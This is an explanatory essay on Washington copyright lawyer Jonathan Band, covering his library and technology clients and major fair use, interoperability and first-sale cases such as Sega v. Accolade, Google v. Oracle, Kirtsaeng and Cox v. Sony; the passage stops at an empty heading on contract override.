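# Jonathan Band: the career and copyright views of a Washington lawyer for libraries and technology companies

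## Career, clients and the law they work with

Jonathan Band is a copyright lawyer in Washington, D.C., who represents library associations and technology companies before Congress, federal agencies and the courts. For about four decades he has argued that copyright should allow copying that serves competition, research and access to knowledge. He also thinks that training AI models on copyrighted works is generally fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. His views on AI receive attention largely because of his earlier work. The Supreme Court cited one of his briefs in *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons*, and lower courts cited others in the Google Books and HathiTrust cases about the mass scanning of library books. In 2023 the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) interviewed him about fair use and AI, according to MediaWell's *Generative AI and Copyright* (2023).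 In April 2026 he testified before the House subcommittee that handles intellectual property and artificial intelligence.

Band graduated from Harvard College in 1982 and Yale Law School in 1985, then spent twenty years in the Washington office of the law firm Morrison & Foerster, thirteen of them as a partner. In May 2005 Band opened their own firm, Jonathan Band PLLC, also known by its web name, policybandwidth. The firm lists seventeen law review articles, more than 175 blog posts and three books among Band's writings. The books, the *Interfaces on Trial* series, are about copyright in the parts of a program that other programs must match.

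Band also taught courses on copyright law and the intellectual property legislative process as an adjunct professor at Georgetown University Law Center, though the dates are unclear. Jonathan Band PLLC's *Biography*, an undated document on a Senate committee's website, lists Band as a current adjunct. It mentions a 2017 award, so it dates from that year or later, and it probably accompanied a September 2018 hearing at which the committee introduced Band the same way. The firm's current page describes the teaching in the past tense. The 2017 award was the American Library Association's L. Ray Patterson Copyright Award. The advocacy group Public Knowledge later gave Band an intellectual property award, according to the group's *The 2024 Annual IP3 Awards* (2024).

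### Exclusive rights and fair use

Copyright gives the owner of a work a set of exclusive rights. Only the owner may copy the work, distribute copies, adapt it, or perform or display it in public, and anyone else needs permission unless an exception applies. Fair use is the broadest exception in US law. The statute, 17 U.S.C. § 107, tells courts to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
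- the nature of the copyrighted work;
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
- the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

Suppose a reviewer quotes two paragraphs of a new novel to show that the dialogue is wooden. The first factor favours the reviewer because quoting the novel to criticise it is transformative (it adds a new purpose or character). The second favours the novelist because copyright protects creative works most strongly. The third favours the reviewer because two paragraphs are very little of a whole book. The fourth does too, because nobody will read the review as a substitute for the novel, and sales lost because the criticism puts readers off don't count. A court would almost certainly call this fair. If the reviewer posted the entire novel underneath the review, the last two factors would favour the novelist and the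 use would probably not be fair.

### What a policy practice does

Much of Band's work is trying to shape the law before a client gets into trouble under it. He drafts or opposes bills, testifies, negotiates over treaties, and files amicus briefs, which are written arguments to a court from someone who is not a party to the case. The firm's biography lists two bills first. One became the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which restricts breaking digital locks and shields online services from some liability for what their users do. The other, the Stop Online Piracy Act of 2011 (SOPA), never became law.

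SOPA was meant to reach foreign pirate sites. Maria Pallante, head of the US Copyright Office, supported it in *Statement of Maria A. Pallante* (2011), arguing that some websites, often offshore, built their whole business on infringing American books, software, films and music with impunity. The higher education technology association EDUCAUSE (2011) accepted the aim but objected to the new risks and duties for ordinary websites, including those that universities host, and to a provision on the domain name system, which matches web addresses to computers. The Library Copyright Alliance raised narrower objections in *LCA Writes Letter to House Judiciary Committee on SOPA Act* (2011). It argued that the bill's definition of wilfulness and its criminal penalties for public performances could together threaten library and teaching activities.

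Band's biography says only that he represented clients on the drafting of SOPA. The November letter has no named author, and *Library Copyright Alliance Sends Letter of Support* (Price, 2011) credits Brandon Butler of the ARL with a December follow-up. So neither letter is good evidence of what Band personally wrote or thought.

Band says he has testified before Congress ten times. Public Knowledge gave the same figure in 2024, so the total is now at least eleven. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Register of Copyrights Selection and Accountability Act* (2019) transcribes a 2018 hearing on whether the President, instead of the Librarian of Congress, should appoint the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Keith Kupferschmid, chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, a group that advocates for strong copyright, supported the change. He argued that copyright's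 importance to the economy justified it and that the existing process gave Congress no direct input. Band opposed it on behalf of the libraries, arguing that a political appointee would be less likely to balance the interests of everyone with a stake in copyright.

The same two witnesses faced each other again on April 21, 2026, over the Pro Codes Act. Governments often adopt a private body's technical standard, such as a fire code, by citing it in a regulation without reprinting the text. The bill would let the private body keep its copyright in the standard if it posted the text free online. In *Testimony of Jonathan Band on Behalf of the Library Copyright Alliance*, Band (2026) argued that no one can own the law and that a read-only page that requires a user account gives poor access to it. He conceded that the Supreme Court has not ruled directly on standards that a law merely cites,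 and proposed that agencies copy the text of such standards into their regulations. According to ARL's *Library Copyright Alliance Testifies Against Pro Codes Act* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Darrell Issa, pressed Band on whether making money from standards is fair use. Band answered that it depends on the circumstances, as it does under the four-factor test for fair use.

Band represented US libraries at the World Intellectual Property Organization in support of the Marrakesh Treaty, which allows accessible copies for people with print disabilities and lets those copies cross borders. Other clients sought his advice on trade agreements with copyright chapters, including the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

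### The two main clients

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade association of communications, technology and internet firms that employ more than 1.6 million people. The Library Copyright Alliance (LCA) is the joint copyright policy body of two associations, the American Library Association, which has more than 50,000 members, and the Association of Research Libraries (ARL), which has 123 member libraries. In January 2009 the LCA described itself as five associations, including those of the law and medical librarians.

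Band's published list of amicus briefs, which he calls partial, has 51 entries. The CCIA is a client in 28 of them and the LCA in 12. The CCIA briefs extend well beyond copyright, to patent cases such as *eBay v. MercExchange* and *KSR v. Teleflex*. The LCA briefs all date from 2010 to 2019 and deal with matters such as scanning, lending and electronic course reserves. Of the other 11 briefs, two are for the American Library Association alone, two are for NetCoalition, a group of internet companies, and one is for the *Harvard Lampoon* in a 1993 case about parody. A few of these 11 do not concern copyright, such as the brief for the United Negro College Fund in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, on university admissions. No record company, film studio or book publisher appears among the clients.

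None of the biographies or award notices says when Band began to act for the LCA. American Libraries (2017) wrote that Band had represented library associations for nearly 20 years, and in the same year C&RL News' *Washington Hotline* gave a figure of more than 20 years for libraries and technology associations combined. This suggests that Band's library work in general began in the late 1990s. The earliest documents are a brief that Band filed for the American Library Association in 2002 and comments on copyright damages that Band helped to draft for the LCA and others in 2008. In August 2009, *Life in a Google Book Search World* in Inside Higher Ed called Band the LCA's legal counsel. Band's work for the LCA had therefore begun by 2008, and quite possibly a decade earlier.

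### *Cox v. Sony*

Band's most prominent recent work for technology clients concerns Cox Communications, an internet service provider whose subscribers shared music illegally. Sony and other music companies sued Cox itself. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), they relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices and argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who failed to pay. A Virginia jury awarded the companies $1 billion. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit rejected one of the two grounds of liability and ordered a new calculation of damages, but upheld the other, contributory infringement, because Cox had kept providing service to people it knew would infringe. The Supreme Court had to decide whether that knowledge was enough to make Cox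 liable.

Schruers, Sternburg and Band (2025), in *Brief of Computer & Communications Industry Association as Amicus Curiae*, answered that it was not, and that contributory infringement requires intent. Band was counsel of record, and his two co-authors work at the CCIA. Their argument is mostly historical. In *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911) the Supreme Court held a film seller liable for an unauthorised *Ben Hur* because the seller had advertised the infringing use, and contrasted this with a liquor seller who merely knows that a buyer may do something unlawful. In 1971 an appeals court restated the rule as requiring knowledge and a material contribution. The Supreme Court protected the maker of the Betamax video recorder in 1984 because the machine had substantial lawful uses, and Band and his co-authors read its decision in *Grokster* (2005) as a return to intent. The lower courts nevertheless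 continued to base liability on knowledge.

Web hosts, payment processors and domain name system operators all know that some of their customers infringe. Under a knowledge test, Schruers and colleagues wrote, a provider could safely deal only with vetted customers who could cover its losses. They also rejected a compromise that would make a provider liable only if it failed to take "simple measures", because a rightsholder could call any neglected measure simple.

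On March 25, 2026, the Court ruled for Cox. All nine justices agreed on the result, and seven joined the opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Under the Court's rule, a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and a plaintiff can show that intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, neither of which Cox had done. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wanted to leave room for liability where a provider takes affirmative steps to aid and abet infringement, Mann reports in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*. The brief had proposed a test of intent to "aid and abet", so the majority's rule is, if anything, narrower than the one Band and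 the CCIA had asked for.

It is hard to tell how much the brief contributed, because the US government also argued on Cox's side, and Google and X Corp. filed briefs too. The LCA joined a separate brief for Cox with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, so both of Band's main clients backed the winner. The Motion Picture Association, the Authors Guild and the Copyright Alliance were among those who filed for Sony. The loss matters to their side because, as Mann points out, individual infringers are much harder to find than an internet provider. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) put the size of the recorded music industry, which had an interest in the outcome, at $17.7 billion.

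### Advocacy for paying clients

An obvious objection to Band's views is that clients pay for many of the arguments and stand to gain if courts accept them. Technology firms benefit from narrow liability and broad fair use, and libraries also have a stake because they copy, scan and lend. The two groups are more closely connected than the client list suggests. The Library Copyright Alliance and the CCIA signed a joint brief in *Emmerich v. Particle Media* in March 2026. The guests at the reception for Band's 2017 library award included a senior policy counsel from Google and the CCIA's Matthew Schruers, whom *American Libraries* described as a former protégé of Band's. Libraries' support for the technology companies' position is therefore not fully independent.

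Band is usually open about representing clients, which answers part of this criticism. The Senate committee listed Band in 2018 only as a Georgetown professor, but Band named the LCA in the second sentence of the testimony and added that the Library of Congress belonged to one of its associations. Witnesses on the other side, such as Kupferschmid, also speak for interested parties. The soundness of a legal argument depends on statutes and decisions that anyone can look up, whoever paid for the brief. In *Cox* the Court adopted a test based on intent after hearing the opposing case in full.

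Band has held much the same position since long before generative AI existed, so the AI companies are unlikely to have bought it. But clients choose lawyers whose views suit them, so his record would probably look consistent whether or not clients had influenced his views. It is safer to read a brief as the client's position and to look for Band's own opinions in his books, blog posts and interviews. Even there the distinction can be unclear, because the ARL, which interviewed Band about AI in 2023, is one of the LCA's two members.

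## Copyright in software interfaces

A video game runs on a console only if it sends the signals the console requires. Those signals are part of an interface, the part of a program that other programs or devices must match to work with it. Since the 1990s Band has argued that copyright should not cover interfaces, and that a company should be free to study a rival's program, work out its interface and use that interface in its own product. Otherwise the first seller in a market could decide who makes compatible products. Customers who already owned a console and games, or who had spent years learning one company's commands, could not easily switch, and copyright would keep competitors from offering them compatible products.

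In *Interfaces on Trial 3.0*, a post on the CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project blog, Band divides the dispute into two questions. The first is whether copyright protects the parts of a program needed for interoperability, the ability of separately made programs or devices to work together. The second is whether copyright can forbid the incidental copying needed to find those elements, even if the elements themselves are unprotected. Band answers no to both. He admits to being "hardly an objective observer" after more than 30 years of advocating for developers of compatible products.

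Companies with popular interfaces have a serious case for copyright protection. A designer decides which functions a program will offer, what to call them and how to group them, and those decisions affect whether other programmers want to build on it. If a dozen designs would have worked, the one the designer picked looks like creative expression, much as a novel's plot does. A rival that copies it avoids the work of designing its own and the risk that nobody will adopt it, and also gains customers and programmers who learned the original. A company that expects such copying has less reason to invest in an interface. In 1986 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit gave this side most of what it wanted when it held in *Whelan v. Jaslow* that a program's idea is its overall purpose, and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression, which copyright can protect.

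### *Sega v. Accolade*

The computer game maker Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It looked into a licence but gave up because Sega would have insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. So Accolade bought a console and three Sega cartridges, and its engineers wired in a decompiler to turn the cartridges' machine code into code that a programmer can read. They printed the code, looked for parts the three games shared, and altered the programs to see what each change did. They then wrote a manual of the interface's requirements, which Accolade used to adapt games it had mostly developed for other machines.

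A later version of the console checked each cartridge for the letters S-E-G-A, so Accolade added a file of about 20 to 25 bytes that included them. Accolade's employees said this was the only Sega code in the games, which were between 500,000 and 1.5 million bytes each.

In April 1992 a trial judge ordered Accolade to stop disassembling Sega's code and to stop selling the resulting games. Belgard wrote in *Microprocessor Report* that the decision "effectively outlawed" disassembly. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed the decision, but Judge Reinhardt (1992), in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, rejected Accolade's broadest argument. Accolade had argued that intermediate copying (making copies while developing a product, without releasing those copies to the public) cannot infringe unless the finished product resembles the original. The printouts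 and computer files were copies under the statute, so Accolade needed an exception, and only fair use applied.

Accolade had to copy whole programs because companies sell software as object code, the zeros and ones that a processor reads. A person can learn an accounting system by reading a textbook, without copying a sentence. But the parts of a game's code that deal with the console never appear on the screen, so an engineer has to translate the code to understand them, and the translation is itself a copy. Even translating by hand requires copying, because nobody can remember millions of digits. The engineer could not translate the interface alone, because nobody outside Sega knew which part of the code it was.

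The trial judge had suggested two ways around this, and Reinhardt rejected both. Peeling the chip to expose its circuits yields only a diagram of the same zeros and ones. In a "clean room", programmers work from a functional specification without seeing the rival's code, but someone has to discover the specification first.

Three of the four fair use factors favoured Accolade. Its purpose was commercial, but it had copied the code to study functional requirements that copyright does not protect, and the public gained more independently designed games. The nature of the work also favoured Accolade, because a ban on disassembly would give Sega a monopoly over functional features without having to meet the requirements for a patent. The amount copied counted only slightly against Accolade, because its final use of the code was limited. On market effect, Reinhardt distinguished between replacing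 a work and competing with it. A player might well buy both Accolade's *Mike Ditka Power Football* and Sega's *Joe Montana Football*, and Sega's attempt to shut out competitors was not a strong equitable reason to reject fair use.

Sega also accused Accolade of free riding on the time and money Sega had put into the Genesis. Reinhardt answered by citing *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), in which the Supreme Court held that copyright rewards originality, not hard work.

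The decision allows disassembly only when it is the only way to reach the unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason. Sega could still claim that the finished games infringed. How the copier got the program also matters. A month earlier, in *Atari v. Nintendo*, the Federal Circuit had accepted the same principle but ruled against Atari. Tener explained in *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering* (1993) that this was partly because Atari had used an illicitly obtained copy of Nintendo's source code.

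### Filtering out the interface

*Sega* dealt with how a competitor may find an interface. The leading test for how much of it the competitor may then reuse comes from a case the Second Circuit, in New York, had decided four months earlier.

Computer Associates sold a scheduling program for IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests so that the program could run on different operating systems. A programmer who left for a competitor, Altai, took ADAPTER's source code and secretly copied parts of it into Altai's equivalent component, making up about 30% of that component's code. When Altai learned this from the lawsuit, it locked the code away and had eight other programmers rewrite the component. Altai accepted liability for the first version, at a cost of $364,444. The appeal was about the rewrite, which contained none of ADAPTER's code but, according to Computer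 Associates, kept its structure.

Judge Walker (1992), in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.*, set out a test with three steps:

1. Abstraction. The court breaks the original program down into levels, from individual instructions up through modules to the program's overall purpose.
2. Filtration. At each level the court removes whatever copyright does not protect. This includes ideas, structure that efficiency dictates, material in the public domain, and anything that outside factors required, such as compatibility with other programs.
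3. Comparison. The court asks whether the defendant copied any of what remains, and how important that part is to the whole program.

Altai won on the rewritten version. The test helps Band's argument, but it may not protect a company that copies an interface whose original maker designed it freely. Suppose an operating system accepts dates only in the order year, month, day. A scheduling program has to send dates in that order, so if the scheduler's maker sues, the court disregards the order at the second step. The operating system's maker, however, chose the order freely. If it sues a rival whose system accepts the same programs, it can argue that no outside factor dictated the order. The Federal Circuit later used much the same reasoning against Google.

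Computer Associates and some of its supporters argued that narrow protection would discourage research, because program structure takes so much time and money to design. Walker granted that they had a point and expected the test to narrow protection, but relied on *Feist* to reject the argument. *Feist* is a good answer about what copyright law rewards, but it doesn't show that companies will keep investing as much. On that question Walker cited only academic critics, who thought that *Whelan* let the first company keep basic techniques to itself. Walker also conceded that the limits of protection for program structure were "not completely clear". Butler's *Pragmatism in Software Copyright* (1992) was harsher, arguing that the opinion failed to establish a coherent doctrine.

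The Tenth Circuit adopted a version of the test in 1993, in a dispute between Gates Rubber and a competitor, Bando American. Gates made industrial belts and had a program that helped its salespeople choose the right belt for a machine. Steven Piderit left Gates for Bando American and produced a similar program there. The trial court found that the defendants had infringed copyright in ten elements of the Gates program and misappropriated trade secrets. Band, then at Morrison & Foerster, was one of the lawyers on the appeal brief for Bando American, Piderit and two other people.

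Judge Ebel (1993), in *The Gates Rubber Company v. Bando Chemical Industries, Limited*, suggested six levels for the abstraction step: main purpose, structure, modules, algorithms and data structures, source code, and object code. The court then sent the copyright claims back because the trial court had not properly filtered out unprotectable elements. The trial court had given special weight to mathematical constants that Gates had found through thousands of hours of testing. Those constants describe how belts behave, so they are facts, which copyright does not protect. But the defendants still lost on trade secrets, because the constants were valuable and Gates had kept them confidential.

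*Gates* was therefore only a partial win for Band's clients, and it did little for interoperability. Ebel listed compatibility requirements among the things a court may filter out, but declined in a footnote to rule on interfaces. The facts also differed greatly from those of *Sega*, since there was evidence that Piderit had brought a pirated copy of the program to Bando.

### The first two books and the DMCA

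Band and Masanobu Katoh published *Interfaces on Trial: Intellectual Property and Interoperability in the Global Software Industry* with Westview Press in 1995. It is a history of the debate, which they thought was largely over by then. Several US appeals courts had sided with developers of compatible products, and a European directive required member states to permit reverse engineering for interoperability.

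The DMCA, passed in 1998, banned breaking digital locks in section 1201. Under that ban, a competitor could violate the law just by gaining access to the code of a locked program, even if *Sega* would have allowed the copying that followed. Congress therefore included an exception for reverse engineering in section 1201(f). A person who has lawfully obtained the right to use a copy of a program may break the lock for the sole purpose of identifying and analysing the elements that an independently created program needs to work with it. The exception also allows people to make the necessary tools, and to share those tools and their findings for the same purpose.

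The exception does not apply if the information was already readily available to the person, or if the work involves copyright infringement. It covers locks on programs but not on films, a distinction a federal court in New York drew in 2000 in a case about software that decrypted DVDs. It also gives little protection against a licence that forbids reverse engineering. In *Davidson & Associates v. Jung* (2005), volunteers had built a free alternative to the online service for Blizzard's games. The Eighth Circuit enforced the licence against them and denied them the exception because their server let people play unauthorised copies. Band had filed a brief in the case for the CCIA and the Open Source & Industry Alliance. The Librarian of Congress can grant further exemptions every three years, and some concern interoperability.

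*Interfaces on Trial 2.0*, which Band and Katoh published with MIT Press in 2011, covers 1995 to 2010 and concentrates on the DMCA's effects on interoperability. It also covers the debate in the Pacific Rim where, according to Band, dominant US companies opposed exceptions for reverse engineering in Australia, Hong Kong and Korea, with help from the US Trade Representative. When Band and Katoh submitted the manuscript in 2010, they believed there was now a global consensus that copyright should not interfere with interoperability, but Oracle sued Google that same year.

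### *Google v. Oracle*

Java is a programming language and platform that Oracle acquired when it bought Sun Microsystems. It includes a large library of ready-made tasks, such as finding the larger of two numbers, that a programmer can call on by typing short commands. Declaring code gives each task its name and place in the library, while implementing code carries the task out. The tasks and commands together make up an application programming interface, or API.

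Google wrote its own implementing code for its Android phone software but copied the declaring code from 37 Java libraries so that Java programmers could keep using the commands they knew. The copied code came to about 11,500 lines out of 2.86 million, or 0.4%, according to Law Street Media's *SCOTUS Sides with Google in Computer Code Copyright Suit Against Oracle*. About a hundred Google engineers worked for more than three years to create Android, according to ABA Journal's *Google's use of Java code was fair use, SCOTUS rules*. Google said that such copying was common practice and that nobody could have written the functional code another way. Oracle called it "an egregious act of plagiarism", according to AllSides' *Supreme Court sides with Google in $8 billion copyright dispute with Oracle* (2021).

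The trial judge ruled in 2012 that copyright did not protect the declaring code. The appeal went to the Federal Circuit, which specialises in patents, because Oracle's original complaint had included patent claims. In May 2014 that court ruled for Oracle. It reasoned that Sun could have named and organised the tasks in many ways, and that protection depended on the choices open to Sun when it wrote the code, not those open to Google later. The court said Google's wish for compatibility could matter only to fair use. Band thought the court had ignored 25 years of software copyright law. In 2016 a jury found that the copying was fair use, but in March 2018 the Federal Circuit overturned the verdict. It held that Google had used the code for its original purpose in a competing platform and had harmed Oracle's market.

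Band was counsel of record on six CCIA briefs in *Google v. Oracle*, three in the Federal Circuit and three in the Supreme Court. One of them, *Brief Amicus Curiae of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2017), supported Google when Oracle appealed the jury's verdict. The US government supported Oracle and argued on its side in the Supreme Court, according to the docket in Certpool's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.*

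On April 5, 2021, the Supreme Court ruled six to two for Google in an opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer. All four fair use factors favoured Google. On the nature of the work, Breyer found the declaring code "inherently bound together" with the unprotected idea of how the interface organises tasks and with code that Google had written itself, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman. The purpose was transformative because Google took what programmers needed to apply their existing skills to a new smartphone platform. On the amount, Breyer gave weight to the millions of lines that Google had not copied. Android was not a market substitute for Java SE, the version of Java at issue. The jury could have found that Oracle would have failed to enter the smartphone market anyway, and the copying may have helped Oracle by strengthening Java's position among programmers, according to Faegre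 Drinker (2021).

This goes further than *Sega* in one respect, because Google shipped the copied lines in its finished product, whereas Accolade kept its copies almost entirely in-house.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, objected that the majority had skipped the question of whether copyright protects the code. In Thomas's view, Congress had protected declaring code as fully as implementing code, and the majority's analysis of the second fair-use factor undid that choice. He also rejected the 0.4% figure, arguing that the copied code should be compared only with the rest of the declaring code, because that was what attracted programmers. Apple and Microsoft, he noted, had written their own declaring code. As evidence of market harm, he cited Amazon, which had paid to use Java in its Kindle devices and then used the free availability of Android to negotiate a 97.5%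 discount. Thomas also thought that if the majority feared monopoly, Google was the greater threat. The Amazon example is better evidence for the free-riding argument than anything Sega had, because it shows an existing customer paying far less once a free alternative appeared.

Band tells the story of the litigation in the third book, *Interfaces on Trial 3.0*, which he wrote without Katoh and offers as a free download. It starts in 2010 and also covers later DMCA disputes and *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, a 2012 decision in which, in Band's reading, the European Union's top court took much the same approach as earlier US law. Band released two versions with different subtitles. After the 2016 verdict, he introduced the interim version, subtitled *Oracle America v. Google and Beyond*, in the Disruptive Competition Project's *Announcing Interfaces on Trial 3.0*. *PIJIP Counsel Jonathan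 Band publishes new book "Interfaces on Trial 3.0"* (Mathur-Ashton, 2021) confirms that the final version of July 2021 is subtitled *Google v. Oracle America and Beyond*.

Band wrote that the software industry "issued a collective sigh of relief" at the ruling in *Google v. Oracle*. His side won, but the Court did not decide whether copyright covers APIs. The majority assumed "purely for argument's sake" that it covered the whole API, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* In Band's view, a developer who reuses an interface needs no defence because copyright does not protect the interface. After the ruling, the developer may still have to prove fair use, which depends on the facts of each case and took Google more than ten years. The Court also said that it was not overturning or modifying its earlier fair use cases, as Dorsey & Whitney's *Google v. Oracle* (2021)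 points out, so a company that copies an interface for a less novel product than Android could still lose.

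## Copyright and libraries

A library can lend a book only because copyright law makes an exception for it. Other exceptions let libraries replace damaged copies, scan books for searching, and make versions that blind readers can use. Band has defended these exceptions in court for library associations, and has tried to stop publishers from overriding them by contract. Authors and publishers reply that many of these uses reduce their sales, or at least deprive them of licence fees they should be paid.

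### Lending and *Kirtsaeng*

The copyright owner's exclusive right to distribute copies includes lending, but the first sale doctrine limits that right. Once the copyright owner has sold a copy, whoever owns it may lend it, resell it or give it away without permission. A library that buys one copy of a novel can lend it to a hundred readers without paying the publisher again, but it can't print a second copy.

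The rule applies to copies "lawfully made under this title", where "this title" is the part of the US Code that contains copyright law. The meaning is clear for a book printed in the United States, but for one printed in China, the phrase could mean either that the printing met the standards of US copyright law or that it took place where US copyright law applies. On the second reading, first sale does not cover the book.

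Supap Kirtsaeng, a Thai mathematics student at American universities, had friends and family buy English-language textbooks cheaply in Thailand and post them to him, then resold them in the United States at a profit. The publisher, John Wiley & Sons, had authorised the Asian editions for sale only outside the United States. It sued him in 2008, and a jury awarded it $600,000 for eight titles, according to the Supreme Court's *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2013). The Second Circuit upheld the award, ruling that the first-sale doctrine covers only copies made in the United States.

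The ruling applied to library books too, although Wiley was not suing a library. In *Brief of Amici Curiae the American Library Association*, Butler and Band (2012) represented the three associations that then made up the LCA. They said US libraries held about 200 million books from foreign publishers, citing a 2010 post on a cataloguing blog. The number printed abroad was probably much larger because American publishers also use foreign printers. From import and sales figures, they calculated that more than a third of the books sold in the United States in 2010 were printed abroad. Librarians often can't tell which books were printed abroad. WorldCat, a global catalogue of library collections, gives the place of manufacture for less than 3% of titles.

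Libraries would therefore have to stop lending such books or risk lawsuits, and might have to buy a lending licence with each new purchase. Butler and Band believed that fair use ought to protect lending, but conceded that the result in a trial court was "difficult to predict with any certainty". They also proposed that if the Court ruled for Wiley, it should at least apply first sale to foreign-made copies lawfully sold in the United States.

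The Supreme Court ruled for Kirtsaeng, six to three. Justice Breyer reasoned that "under" can simply mean "in accordance with", that the statutory phrase does not mention geography, and that the older judge-made rule made no geographical distinction. He then considered the practical consequences, citing the library brief for the 200 million books, the difficulty of learning where a book was printed, and the weaknesses of the libraries' other defences. ARL described this as "extensive reliance" on the brief, which is a little generous, since the libraries' evidence takes up two paragraphs and Breyer also drew on briefs from used-book dealers, technology companies, retailers and museums. But the libraries' evidence helped him show that Wiley's reading would cause problems far beyond the textbook trade.

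In her Supreme Court dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg started from a separate section of the Act that bans unauthorised imports. She argued that Congress had meant to let publishers keep cheap foreign editions out of the American market, and that the majority had left the ban with almost no effect. The Act also lets a library import up to five copies of a book for lending. Ginsburg asked why Congress would have set that limit if anyone could import foreign copies freely.

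She also thought the majority's fears for libraries were exaggerated. She pointed out that nobody had sued a library over foreign-made books in the three decades since a court first adopted Wiley's reading. Breyer answered that a law that works only when nobody enforces it is not a sound law. She argued too that a library could lend any foreign-made book once the copyright owner had authorised its sale in the United States. Butler and Band had proposed a similar fallback. This would have protected much of what libraries lend, but not everything. The import exception allows only one copy of a film, for archival purposes, and a library often can't prove how an old book reached the country.

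The decision still hurt publishers. Breyer conceded that they might find it harder to charge different prices in different countries, but he found no basic principle of copyright that entitled them to do so. *Statement by Stephen M. Smith, Wiley's President & CEO* (2013) called the decision a loss for the US economy and for students and authors around the world. Students in poorer countries may lose the most, because a publisher that cannot stop cheap foreign copies from entering the United States has a reason to raise its prices abroad.

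### Scanning whole libraries

First sale does not allow a library to make copies, so the disputes over mass scanning depended on fair use. In 2004 Google began to scan books from major research libraries. It kept the scans, built a searchable index from them, and let each library download scans of the books it had supplied. Several of the universities pooled their copies in a shared digital library called HathiTrust, which held more than ten million works by 2014. By then Google had scanned about twice as many, most of them out of print.

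Members of the public who searched HathiTrust for a word saw only which pages it appeared on and how often it appeared on each. Readers with a certified print disability, such as blindness, could get the full text, although only the University of Michigan offered this at the time. Member libraries could also replace a lost or damaged book from the scan if they could not buy another at a fair price.

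Google showed more, displaying up to three "snippets" per search, each usually an eighth of a page. Repeating the search brought up the same three. A user could see others by searching for different words, so Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, where a few lines might be all the reader wanted. It also removed any book from snippet view if the rightsholder asked.

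The Authors Guild, a membership organisation for published authors, sued Google in 2005 and HathiTrust in 2011. It objected that both had copied entire books without permission, and that hackers could get hold of the scans and put the books online for free. It also argued that free scanning would destroy a potential market for licensing books for search.

The Second Circuit's *Authors Guild, Inc. v. HathiTrust* (2014) held that HathiTrust's full-text search was fair use. The court found the purpose transformative because a list of page numbers does not resemble a book and authors do not write books to make them searchable. HathiTrust had to copy whole books to make their full text searchable. The lost licence fees did not count as market harm because page numbers do not replace a book. The libraries had shown that they protected the servers from hackers with locked racks and biometric sensors,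 and the plaintiffs offered almost no evidence against this.

The Guild also argued that Congress's detailed exception for library copying, in section 108 of the Act, left libraries no room to claim fair use. Band had filed a separate brief on this question for the LCA in the trial court. The appeals court rejected the argument in a footnote because section 108 itself preserves fair use.

The trial judge had called access for print-disabled readers transformative, but the appeals court disagreed, because a blind person who listens to a novel is using it for the purpose its author intended. The court still found the use fair, because a congressional report on the 1976 Act had given copies for blind readers as an example of fair use, and the market for accessible editions was so small that authors commonly gave up their royalties on them. The court did not approve the replacement copies and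 sent that issue back to the trial judge.

Google's case was more difficult because Google is a business and showed actual text. In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc.* (2015), the Second Circuit nevertheless held that snippets help a searcher judge whether a book is relevant without meaningfully substituting for it. The court accepted that snippets might cost authors some sales, but said that a reader who tried to piece a book together from them would get something "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete" (as quoted by the U.S. Copyright Office). The court limited its approval of snippets to "present conditions", so Google could lose it by showing much more text or guarding the scans badly.

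In its petition to the Supreme Court, the Authors Guild (2015) argued that a transformative use must create new expression, and that Google had only made verbatim copies for a search engine that earns it money. The American Society of Journalists and Authors, or ASJA (2016), added that snippets were hurting writers' livelihoods. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Google had earlier agreed to a settlement that compensated rightsholders, which was some evidence that it would pay, but the settlement would also have let it make much more extensive use of the books. A judge rejected the settlement in 2011 as unfair to authors who had not taken part. The Second Circuit later held that authors have no exclusive right to supply information about their own work.

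Denny Chin, the trial judge in the Google case, cited the library associations to show that Google Books helps librarians find sources and check citations. Band gives no details of the citation in *HathiTrust*. In the Google case, as in *Kirtsaeng*, the libraries mainly contributed practical evidence about how people use books.

### *Capitol Records v. ReDigi*

ReDigi tried to apply first sale to digital files. It ran an online market for second-hand music, and its software moved a song from the seller's computer to ReDigi's server piece by piece, deleting each piece from the computer after copying it. Band filed a brief supporting ReDigi on behalf of the LCA and the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. A win for ReDigi would have strengthened the case for letting libraries lend files as they lend books.

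In December 2018 the Second Circuit ruled for the record companies. First sale lets an owner pass on a particular copy but not make a new one, and the file that reached ReDigi's server was a new copy. The court also rejected ReDigi's fair use defense because ReDigi had not changed the songs or their purpose and was selling them to the record companies' own potential customers. A second-hand file, unlike a worn paperback, is as good as a new one. Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the opinion, had also written the one for Google. The main difference was that Google's copies helped people find books, while ReDigi's were complete replacements for the songs on sale.

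### Contract override

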